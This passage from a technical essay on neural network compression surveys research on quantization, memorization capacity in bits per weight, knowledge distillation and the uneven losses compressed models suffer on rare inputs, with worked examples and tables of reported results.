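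The collapse at 2 bits is due more to these rounding methods than to 2-bit weights themselves. In July 2026, PrismML released Bonsai 27B, two low-bit models based on Qwen3.6 27B, which has 27 billion weights. In one version each weight takes one of three values, and in the other it takes one of two. The two-valued version takes up 3.9 GB, compared with about 54 GB for the original at 16 bits. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), the original averages 85.0 on 15 benchmarks, the three-valued version 80.5 and the two-valued version 76.1. Both low-bit models clearly still work, although these scores don't subtract chance and so look somewhat better than they would on Zhou, Cao and colleagues' scale.

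The losses again vary by task. The two-valued version scores 91.7 in mathematics, against the original's 95.3, and 66.0 on tasks that require calling software tools, against 80.0. Other developers have released large models with three-valued weights, and *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists one of these, a reasoning model with 20 billion weights.

### Whether more training uses up the spare digits

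If some digits are spare, it would be useful to know whether a network uses more of them as it learns. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found evidence that it does. They trained 465 language models on up to 26 billion tokens each, quantized them after training, and recorded how much the loss rose. Most of the models had between 30 and 220 million weights, and the researchers checked their predictions on models with up to 1.7 billion. Their formula for the damage is

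damage = C × (Dᵃ / Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c),

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits per weight after quantization, and the other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. The constants a and b came out similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per weight. If both were 0.5, for example, training the same model on four times as much data would double the damage.

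More data also improves the unquantized model, but with diminishing returns. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues found that at high enough ratios of data to weights, the damage from quantization grows faster than the model improves, so further training makes the quantized model worse. This could matter in practice because developers train small models on far more data than they would if they only wanted to make the best use of training compute. The best ratio for that purpose is about 20 tokens per weight, while Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, was trained on about 2,000.

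Their intuition is that a model trained on more data packs more information into its weights, so disturbing the weights does more harm. Suppose that early in training a weight could lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5 without affecting the loss, but later it has to lie between 0.33 and 0.35. The permitted range is 15 times narrower, so specifying the weight precisely enough to fall within it takes about four more bits. If this happened to most of the weights, a well-trained network would have fewer digits that could be dropped without harm, and its shortest description would be longer.

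Other researchers reached a similar conclusion about data in the same year, but Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues have since challenged it. They argue that the earlier experiments did not separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the learning rate, which sets how large each training update is and which developers usually lower towards the end of training. They quantized hundreds of saved versions of open models, with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from quantization rose early on, stayed almost level for about ten trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, and then rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall.

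They then trained small models themselves. When they used the same kind of learning-rate schedule as Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, damage grew with data, as in the original study. When they held the learning rate constant until a final drop, damage grew more slowly in models with 70 million weights, and models with 160 million weights ended up with about the same damage whether they had seen 10 billion tokens or 100 billion.

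The information account could still be partly right, because the damage from quantization jumps during the same phase in which the model's loss falls sharply. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that when two models reached similar losses with different learning rates, the one trained with the larger rate suffered less damage. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model also reduced the damage. If sensitivity to rounding measured how much a model had learned, equally good models should be about equally sensitive. Sensitivity seems to depend at least as much on how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values, which differs between training runs for reasons that have little to do with how much the model has learned.

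### Measuring storage directly

A more direct way to measure how much a network can store is to train it on data whose information content is known exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with biographies of invented people. For each person, a program randomly picked a birth date from 67,200 possibilities, a birth city from 200, a university from 300, a major from 100 and an employer from 263. It then wrote these facts as English sentences. Because the choices are random, nobody can deduce one from another, and the number of bits in each is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options: 16.0 + 7.6 + 8.2 + 6.6 + 8.0, or about 46 bits per person. The pronoun and the name add a few more bits.

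Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on these biographies and measured how well each model predicted the facts. From this they calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored. This minimum was consistently about 2 bits per weight across different model shapes, sizes and kinds of data. A model with 100 million weights could therefore hold the details of roughly 4 million people. The models could also answer questions about what they had stored, rather than only recite the training text.

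Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per weight. When the training data mixed seven parts useless text with one part biographies, models given 100 exposures to each fact stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the useless text.

Allen-Zhu and Li also quantized the trained models with GPTQ. At 8 bits per weight the models lost none of their knowledge, but at 4 bits they fell from 2 bits of knowledge per weight to 0.7. This is a much larger loss than most benchmarks show at 4 bits. These models stored as many facts as training could put into them, and the test covered all of those facts. An ordinary model may have more spare capacity, or it may lose facts that benchmarks don't test.

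Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole sequence 704. A language model can be used to compress text, because text it considers more probable needs a shorter code. The code length is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. If a trained model shortens the code for a sequence from 704 bits to 100, it must have stored 604 bits about that sequence, since random tokens have no pattern to help it predict them.

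Morris and colleagues added up the savings over all the training sequences and repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. For models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights, this capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

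Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones doubled the file size but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so nearly all of the extra bits stored nothing about the data.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the measurement and got 3.95 bits per weight when they trained all of a small model's weights for a long time. They mainly studied adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per weight, depending on their size and position in the model. Longer training raised every figure. Storage per weight is therefore not a universal constant, but several methods give estimates of a few bits, far fewer than the 16 bits developers normally use for each weight.

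### A capacity limit and what a network contains

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights has a capacity of 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. That is as much data as 3,600 plain-text books of roughly one megabyte each, and more books could fit if compressed, because English is predictable. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per weight, the capacity would be 2 GB, or 2,000 uncompressed books. The model's file takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, and its training text can take up about 7,000 GB, so the model can't have memorized more than a tiny fraction of that text.

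The 3.6 GB figure is a limit on what such a model could hold, not an estimate of what any particular model contains. Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most that a model stores across all the datasets they try, and they reach it by training the model on data it can only memorize. On ordinary text, their models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. As the datasets grew further, the models stored less about each passage and learned more of the patterns that passages share, such as rules of grammar, which may take few bits and apply to millions of sentences.

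Tan and colleagues show that two adapters with the same size, capacity and accuracy can store different amounts of information about their training data. They trained the same adapter to add three-digit numbers, once with supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, and once with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries its own answers and gets a reward when they are right. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter had stored about three times as much information about its particular training examples. When the researchers planted two-digit secrets in the training data, supervised training stored 92% of their bits and reinforcement learning stored none.

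The 3.6 bits a weight can store and the 4 bits at which quantization usually works measure different things, so the first doesn't explain why 4 bits are usually enough. Allen-Zhu and Li's models held only 2 bits of knowledge per weight, yet rounding the weights to 4 bits destroyed most of it, because rounding doesn't repack the information into the space that remains.

Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 27 billion weights can store about 12 GB. The two-valued version of Bonsai 27B takes up 3.9 GB, so it can hold at most a third of that, yet it gets 90% of the original model's average score on 15 benchmarks. Either the original was far from full, or it held a great deal that the benchmarks don't test, or both.

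### Facts per weight over time

Small models have improved quickly. "Densing Law of LLMs" (2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size, where effective size is the number of weights a reference model would need to get the same score. It estimates that the highest density among open models doubles about every three and a half months. If so, a model of any given size should soon perform as well as one of today's models twice as large, and today's large networks must have many more weights than they would need with better training.

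Li (2026) argues in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that this applies to skills but not to facts. A better method of reasoning can replace a worse one and take up less space, but a model can't work out the year an obscure bridge opened from anything else, so it has to store the date. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, many of them about founding years or the work of little-known computer scientists. He assigned most of the tiers using a series of models of increasing size. For example, a question belongs to the fourth tier if the fourth model can answer it and the third cannot.

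Li tested 93 open-weight models of known size, from 135 million weights to 1.6 trillion. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. For these models, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token, as one would expect if facts are spread across the whole network.

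He then added release dates for 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. If density doubles every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should gain as much in that time as they would from having twice as many weights, about 4.5 points, or 1.3 points a month. They actually gained 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which Li could not distinguish from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that relies more on reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

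Li also tried to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, with less success. The 90% error band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so an estimate of 100 billion weights has a band from 31 billion to 320 billion. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The method also underestimates the size of models that refuse to answer when unsure, because a refusal scores zero.

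The first version of the study, from April 2026, was even less reliable. In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two independent researchers found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the study's code did not score models as the study described. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the estimates were unreliable, and later changed the scoring and removed faulty questions. But the two researchers still found no trend over time in any check they tried, including comparisons within the same developer and the same family of models. They added that Li had refuted the Densing Law only for his own questions, and that the law was never meant to cover recall of facts.

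A flat trend doesn't show that models have reached a physical limit. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed hundreds of exposures to store a fact efficiently, and the opening date of a minor bridge may appear only a handful of times in a training set. Developers may also have had no reason to teach small models more such facts. Still, the contrast with reasoning tests shows that some of what a network does can move into a much smaller network, and a short explanation is more plausible for that part. A complete explanation of the network's factual answers can't be short, because it has to include billions of bits of facts.

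### Spare digits

Quantization shows that a trained network needs fewer than sixteen bits per weight. Eight are nearly always enough, four usually are, and with suitable methods even one or two can preserve most of its benchmark performance. This redundancy lowers the upper limit on the length of the network's shortest description.

Quantization may make a single small neuron's computation easier to read. With three-valued weights, the example neuron adds up its first three inputs, ignores the fourth, and multiplies the total by 0.35. But a neuron in a large language model has thousands of inputs, and a reader would still have to learn which of them it adds, which it subtracts and which it ignores. Bonsai 27B still has 27 billion weights, and replacing each with a plus or minus sign doesn't explain why each weight has the sign it does.

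Allen-Zhu and Li's models show that a network can have spare digits in its weights without its answers having a short explanation. Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halved the models' size without losing any knowledge. But a program had randomly chosen every birthday and employer that the models learned, so no account shorter than the list itself could predict their answers. A person might still be able to explain briefly how such a model looks up a birthday, but only by studying the mechanism, which rounding leaves almost unchanged.

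## Distillation: what a smaller student shows about its teacher

Pruning and quantization start from a network's weights, so they may preserve much of its mechanism. Distillation trains a separate student, usually on the teacher's outputs alone. When a much smaller student does as well as its teacher, the task evidently doesn't need a network of the teacher's size. It is harder to tell how much we can learn about the teacher by studying the student.

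### The distillation loss

An ordinary label gives only the right answer. A teacher's probabilities also indicate which wrong answers are almost right. For a photograph of a dog, for instance, a good classifier gives "cat" a higher probability than "car". The probabilities of wrong answers are often tiny, so distillation enlarges them by dividing the logits z (the raw scores behind the probabilities) by a temperature T:

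pᵢ(T) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the task has three classes, and a half-trained student already recognises the dog but treats cats and cars as equally unlikely:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.03% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 57.4% | 34.8% | 7.8% |
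| Student's logits | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Student's probabilities, T = 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Student's probabilities, T = 4 | 69.1% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues proposed the standard loss in 2015. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write it as a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = α × (−log q) + (1 − α) × T² × (−Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log qᵢ(T)).

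Here q is the student's ordinary probability for the correct label, pᵢ(T) and qᵢ(T) are the teacher's and student's softened probabilities, and α sets how much the labels count. The factor T² keeps the teacher's influence about the same when the temperature changes.

In the example, the label term is 0.005, so the student has almost nothing left to learn from the label. At T = 4 the teacher term is 16.1, while a perfect copy of the teacher would score 14.2. Training closes that gap by raising the student's probability for "cat" and lowering its probability for "car". In a language model, the classes are all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the loss applies at every position in the text.

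### Distilling reasoning models

A simpler method is to have the teacher write text and train the student to reproduce it. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned existing open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the student with 32 billion weights did better on every benchmark than a model of the same size that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

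Many developers now also use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher grades each token. Because the student writes the answer, it gets feedback on situations that its own mistakes lead to. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained this way. In the most common version, the loss on a token is the logarithm of the student's probability for it minus the logarithm of the teacher's. If the student gave "Wait" a probability of 40% and the teacher gave it 10%, the loss is log 4, or about 1.39, and the student becomes less likely to write "Wait" at that point.

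Distilling from a better teacher doesn't always improve the student. Li and colleagues took a model with 1.5 billion weights that had been improved by reinforcement learning, and distilled two teachers into it. One was the same model before reinforcement learning, when it was weaker. The other had 7 billion weights and scored slightly higher than the student. With either teacher, the student fell back to about its old level along almost the same path, so the two teachers were nearly interchangeable as training signals despite their very different sizes.

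Developers also use distillation to repair a model after cutting it down. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested two students that NVIDIA made by removing half of Llama 3.1 8B and then distilling the original into the remainder. The students roughly matched the original on knowledge tests, keeping 92% and 95% of its scores, but kept only 47% and 61% on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 30.0% in one and 51.6% in the other. The knowledge percentages are somewhat inflated because the tests are multiple-choice and the scores aren't corrected for guessing.

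### Distillation scaling laws

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out how good a student to expect. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. In outline, it is

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᶜ,

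where N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, a, b and c are positive constants. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve alone, and it grows as the teacher improves.

A teacher can be too good for its student, because the student may fall further short of a better teacher. Suppose a teacher with a loss of 2.40 produces a student with a loss of 2.60, a shortfall of 0.20. A better teacher, with a loss of 2.20, is harder to imitate. If the student now falls short by 0.45, its loss is 2.65, which is worse than before. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

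The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. A large teacher and a small one with the same loss produce equally good students, so we can't infer a teacher's size from the quality of its student. Busbridge and colleagues also found that ordinary training on text always reaches as low a loss as distillation if the student gets enough data or compute. Distillation takes less compute when a suitable teacher already exists.

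Both results suggest that a good small student is mainly evidence about the task, since a small network trained without a teacher could have provided the same evidence. The Densing Law describes a general trend of small models catching up with large ones, and people don't usually treat that trend as a discovery about how the older, larger models worked.

A teacher's computation may take much longer to describe than its student's, even if their answers are identical. Suppose a teacher has stored a table of the million possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 999, and its student has learned to add digit by digit and carry. The student is far smaller, and a description of its method predicts every answer the teacher gives, but it is wrong about how the teacher gets them. Deleting one entry from the table spoils one sum, whereas breaking the student's carrying spoils a large share of them. Someone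 who used the student's method to predict the effects of damaging or editing the teacher would therefore be wrong.

### Students that disagree with their teachers

Real students often fail to match even their teacher's outputs. In 2021 Stanton and colleagues measured how often a student's top answer was the same as its teacher's. Agreement passed 99% for a tiny network classifying handwritten digits. It stayed below 80% for ResNet-56, a deeper image classifier, on photographs in 100 classes, although the student had the same design as its teacher and could have copied it perfectly. When the teacher was a group of five such networks, the highest agreement they found was 86%.

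Some of that agreement came from accuracy rather than imitation, since two good classifiers are both right on many of the same images. Students that had learned from a different teacher often agreed with the first teacher almost as frequently. In some experiments the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it could not have copied the teacher exactly.

Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to training. A student with the same design as its teacher would match it perfectly if it had the same weights. But students that started from random weights settled on different solutions and disagreed with their teachers even on the training images. Agreement approached 100% only when a student started more than a third of the way from random weights to the teacher's.

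Later work has found the same gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) distilled networks into students of the same design, using varying amounts of data, and agreement between student and teacher was always below 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studied language models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. Distillation raised the average scores of the smallest models by up to 10%, but in mathematics a student's score had no significant correlation with how often it gave its teacher's answers. Good students didn't always follow their teachers' reasoning steps either, though the study measured this by overlap in wording, which can miss the same reasoning written in different words.

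Disagreement also weakens the claim that the student is a short description of what the teacher does. Suppose a student matches its teacher on 80% of images in a task with 100 classes. To recover the teacher's answers exactly, we have to store both the student and a list of corrections. Marking which answers differ takes about 0.7 bits per image, and recording the teacher's answers for those images adds about 1.3 bits, averaged over all images. A million images need about 2 million bits of corrections, and the list grows with every new image.

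### Comparing the insides of students and teachers

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internal workings of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights in 12 layers, with those of its student DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million in 6. The models had to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. Both models have an attention head that detects the numbers, one that moves them to the end of the text, and one that helps work out which number comes next. Disabling these heads reduced the teacher's margin in favour of the right answer by between 33% and 42%, and the student's by between 73% and 88%.

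The student also did in one layer what the teacher did in two, and it had no counterpart to a part of the teacher that pushed towards the wrong answer. This is some of the best evidence that distillation can simplify a mechanism. The student has less backup, so an explanation of it has fewer parts to cover. Haskins and Adams found that a student with 4 billion weights also relied more heavily on single parts than its teacher did.

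In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) tested the same pair of models on two other tasks. The student did poorly on one and well on the other. The first task was to work out that John gave the drink to Mary. GPT-2 chose the right name 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Nothing in the student did the job of the heads that find the name in GPT-2. The second task was to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. The student was right 87.3% of the time, against 94.0% for GPT-2. A head in the fifth of the student's six layers attended to the text in almost the same pattern as a head in the tenth of GPT-2's twelve. Haskins and Adams had matched the same two heads in their number task.

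So someone who studied only the student would learn roughly how GPT-2 performs one step in comparing years, but not how it finds names. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives if it fits into the student's fewer layers, but two circuits in one pair of models can't establish that. For the year task, they also checked only the key head, not the whole circuit. DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other layer of GPT-2, so some of the resemblance may come from the copied weights rather than from distillation.

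A single similarity score can hide these differences. Haskins and Adams devised a score that is 1 when a student's parts match the teacher's and matter as much to the task. The student scored 0.92 on the Mary and John task, although their figures imply that it preferred the wrong name on average.

On-policy distillation seems to transfer even less of the teacher's machinery. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) distilled three teachers into a student with 1.5 billion weights. They used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but finds one set of features for several models. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mostly their own, and the student acquired none of them. For at least 98% of the features the student used often, distillation changed how often they were active by no more than 20%.

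In one run, the features that changed most included several for words that mark a new turn in a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, close to the teacher's rate. The student had learned when to use features it already had. A crosscoder covers only one layer and can miss features, so Yu and colleagues' result doesn't rule out changes elsewhere, but it fits other findings about behaviour. In *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), distillation raised a small model's success on a set of competition mathematics problems from 4.2% to 12.0% with one try at each. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved 70.0% and the distilled one 53.3%. Distillation made the model better at finding solutions in a few tries, but apparently made it unable to find some that it could have found before.

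Training on a much stronger teacher's written reasoning may extend what a student can do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-weight student of R1 could solve problems that the model it started from could not, and attributed this to new patterns of reasoning. But those patterns are visible in the teacher's text, so a student can learn to check its work from examples of checking, regardless of how the teacher produced them internally.

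Researchers can also train a student to match its teacher's internal computations. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a term to the loss that makes chosen parts of the student behave like the corresponding parts of a circuit in the teacher. The students used mechanisms aligned with the teacher's and did better than students trained on outputs alone. But someone must find the teacher's circuit first, so the method passes on an explanation that people already have. Other researchers have linked sparse models to dense ones with trained "bridges", which also constrain more than the outputs.

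Even copying a single layer works less well when the student is smaller. In a toy experiment in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a student layer as wide as its teacher reproduced the output directions of many of the teacher's neurons exactly, though it matched their inputs less well. In a narrower student, fewer neurons had a match, and no match was exact.

### Trees, rules and formulas

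If a student need not resemble its teacher internally, engineers can choose one that people can read, such as a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38 degrees, and each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. Each path from the first question to a conclusion is a rule of the form "if this and this, then that". Researchers began fitting trees to neural networks in the 1990s.

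Liu, Wang and Matwin (2018), in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation*, distilled networks that recognised handwritten digits and predicted the outcomes of Connect-4 games into decision trees. They fitted each tree to the teacher's logits instead of the labels, so the tree could also learn which other classes the teacher scored highly. The distilled trees were about 1% to 5% more accurate than ordinary trees of the same depth.

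A reader has to follow at most ten questions to see why a decision tree of depth 10 classified an image of a digit as a 7, but may have to read 1,023 questions leading to 1,024 conclusions to understand the whole tree. Each question is whether a particular pixel is brighter than some threshold, so a reader can check every step and still not learn what makes the digit look like a 7.

Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton proposed soft decision trees in 2017. At each branching point, a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and uses it to set the probability of going left or right. The tree can therefore be trained by the same methods as a neural network, and Liu and colleagues report that distillation improved its accuracy. But the weighted sums also make each branching decision harder to interpret. A soft tree of depth 8 that classifies 784-pixel images of digits has 255 branching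 points and about 200,000 weights. A reader can display the weights at each point as a picture, but still has to work out what they detect, which is the usual problem with interpreting neurons.

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula whose values match a network's outputs. If a network had learned to predict the gravitational force between two bodies, the search might return a constant times the product of the two masses, divided by the square of the distance. That formula would be a short and useful explanation of the function, but the network might still produce those values by interpolating between thousands of stored cases. The search can succeed only if a short formula exists, and the formula must use quantities that mean something to the reader, which individual pixels and tokens rarely do.

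### Logic-gate networks

In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (November 2026), Suh and Jha tried another readable student. Its first layer turns each measurement into a yes or no by comparing it with a threshold. The next layers combine these answers two at a time with logical operators such as AND and OR, and the last layer counts votes for each class. The student uses smooth approximations of the operators and connections during training, and exact ones afterwards.

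Suh and Jha distilled small conventional networks into logic networks on 20 tasks with tabular data, using four variants of the method. The most accurate variant had the following results on seven of the tasks. Accuracy is the average over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Operations are steps such as comparisons, additions and logical operators.

| Task | Teacher's accuracy | Logic network, no distillation | Best distilled logic network | Teacher's operations | Operations in best distilled network |
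|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 47,600 | 73 |
| Mushrooms | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17,400 | 874 |
| Hepatitis C | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.9% | 14,600 | 61 |
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% | 13,200 | 210 |
| Liver disease | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 13,600 | 66 |
| Letters | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 20,100 | 252 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 24,700 | 1,818 |

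Over all 20 tasks, the median loss of accuracy compared with the teacher was about 3 percentage points. On eight tasks the best student came within a point of its teacher or beat it, and on three it was more than 19 points behind. These figures slightly overstate the students' accuracy, because they use whichever of four variants scored best on the test data.

Some of these students are readable. Suh and Jha traced one decision by a smaller hepatitis network, which was 93.6% accurate and used 22 operations and four of the twelve available measurements. It classified a patient as diseased, by eight votes to seven, because one enzyme, ALP, was above 40.62 units per litre and two others, AST and GGT, were below about 55 and 36. Anyone can check that arithmetic, but the trace doesn't show why low AST and GGT should count towards disease when liver damage usually raises them. A doctor would have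 to look for the reason in the data.

The kidney task is the best case for readable students. The student was right about every test patient, so it matched the teacher on the 99% that the teacher got right. A reader with one page of rules could therefore predict almost every output of a network that needs 47,600 operations. Those rules are a short explanation for someone who wants to predict the network's output for the next patient, even if the network computes it differently.

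These students would disappoint people who want the teacher's decisions explained. The kidney student makes no errors on the test patients, so its rules predict none of the teacher's errors there, and errors are often the decisions people most want explained. On the letters task, the gap in accuracy means student and teacher disagree on at least a fifth of cases. Three of the four mushroom students match their teacher perfectly on the test data, but each takes at least 874 operations, far more than a person can keep in mind.

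The successes also depend on a few named measurements, such as blood tests, and a small set of possible answers. A language model takes in thousands of tokens and chooses the next one from a large vocabulary. Someone could distill one narrow behaviour at a time, such as whether the model refuses a certain kind of request, but they would first have to find inputs that people can name. The students would also leave out any behaviour that nobody had thought to distill.

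## What compressed networks lose on rare inputs

Pruning and quantization can also remove behaviour that nobody is checking, especially on rare inputs.

### How an average hides a loss

Suppose compression leaves a language model's loss at 2.00 on 99% of tokens but raises it from 4 to 7 on the other 1%. The average loss rises only from 2.02 to 2.05, although the model now gives the correct token about 20 times less probability in those rare cases.

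The average loss would also rise by 0.03 if compression made every token slightly harder to predict, but each correct token would then lose only 3% of its probability. Perplexity is the same in both cases. If further training lowered the loss on common tokens from 2.00 to 1.97, perplexity would return to its original value, but the model would still predict rare tokens just as badly.

Accuracy can hide losses too, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) compressed three models with 8 or 9 billion weights and compared each answer to a factual question before and after compression. After mild compression, such as 4-bit quantization, standard measures showed little damage, but 22% to 35% of the previously correct answers were now wrong. Changes also cancelled out in a test of gender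 stereotypes. One 3-bit method raised a model's preference for stereotypical answers by about 6 percentage points for men and lowered it by about 4 for women, so the overall score hardly changed.

### Atypical photographs

The first clear evidence that compression does uneven damage came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each compression level on each of three datasets to separate the effects of compression from ordinary variation between training runs. They pruned some networks gradually during training and quantized others after training.

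For each class of image, they checked whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the networks' overall accuracy. For each test image, they took the most common answer among the 30 compressed networks and marked the image if this differed from the most common answer among 30 uncompressed ones. ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and 50,000 test images, gave these results:

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that changed significantly more or less than average | Marked images |
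|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 70% sparsity, accuracy was only 1.7 points lower, but more than a third of the classes did significantly better or worse than the average. The classes that did worse lost much more accuracy than the others gained, so a small group of classes accounted for most of the loss.

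The figures for mild compression are weaker evidence than they look. Hooker and colleagues tested a thousand classes at a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 should pass by chance. Only 58 passed with 16-bit weights and 68 with 30% pruning. Using 16-bit weights changed accuracy almost not at all, yet 2,019 images were marked, probably because the votes on those images were close enough to differ between any two groups of 30 networks. The counts at 70% and 90% sparsity are well above these levels.

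The marked images were hard even for uncompressed networks, which got about 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all test images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 images without telling them which ones were marked. About 44% of the marked images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. Marked images were also more likely to show several objects (59% against 40%) and to have a wrong or inadequate label (20% against 9%).

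Some of the changed answers aren't real losses. If a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one answer to the other is no worse. But telling similar crabs apart takes detailed knowledge that helps with very few images, and pruned networks seem to have less of it. They also did worse on blurred, noisy and unusual photographs.

Hooker and colleagues identified the affected ImageNet photographs by looking for disagreement between networks. They describe these photographs as part of the long tail, but they didn't count how many similar images the networks had seen in training.

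### Rare words at 2.6 bits per weight

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 quantized language models on 429 rare English words, such as "pusillanimous" and "gasconade". A typical word in the set occurs about 220 times in a billion words of text. The models had between 350 million and 14 billion weights and came in a file format often used to run models on personal computers. At the lowest precision, each weight took about 2.6 bits.

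Each model had to define every word in one sentence and, separately, write three sentences on a given topic that included the word. The second task is much easier, because the model only has to copy the word from the prompt. Singh and colleagues didn't score whether the models used the words correctly.

Granite-4.0-H-1B, a model with a billion weights, originally defined "dirge" as a mournful song. When compressed to 2.6 bits per weight, it said that "dirge" is not an official English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". It still produced a fluent sentence about taking a dirge through Europe.

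The table shows how five of the models changed between full precision and 2.6 bits per weight.

| Model | Weights | Rare words defined correctly | Rare words included in sentences | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 68% → 54% | 60% → 71% | 26% |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 1.0 billion | 84% → 48% | 91% → 89% | 48% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 72% → 37% | 97% → 93% | 138% |
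| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 87% → 29% | 78% → 53% | 145% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 90% → 87% | 95% → 91% | 45% |

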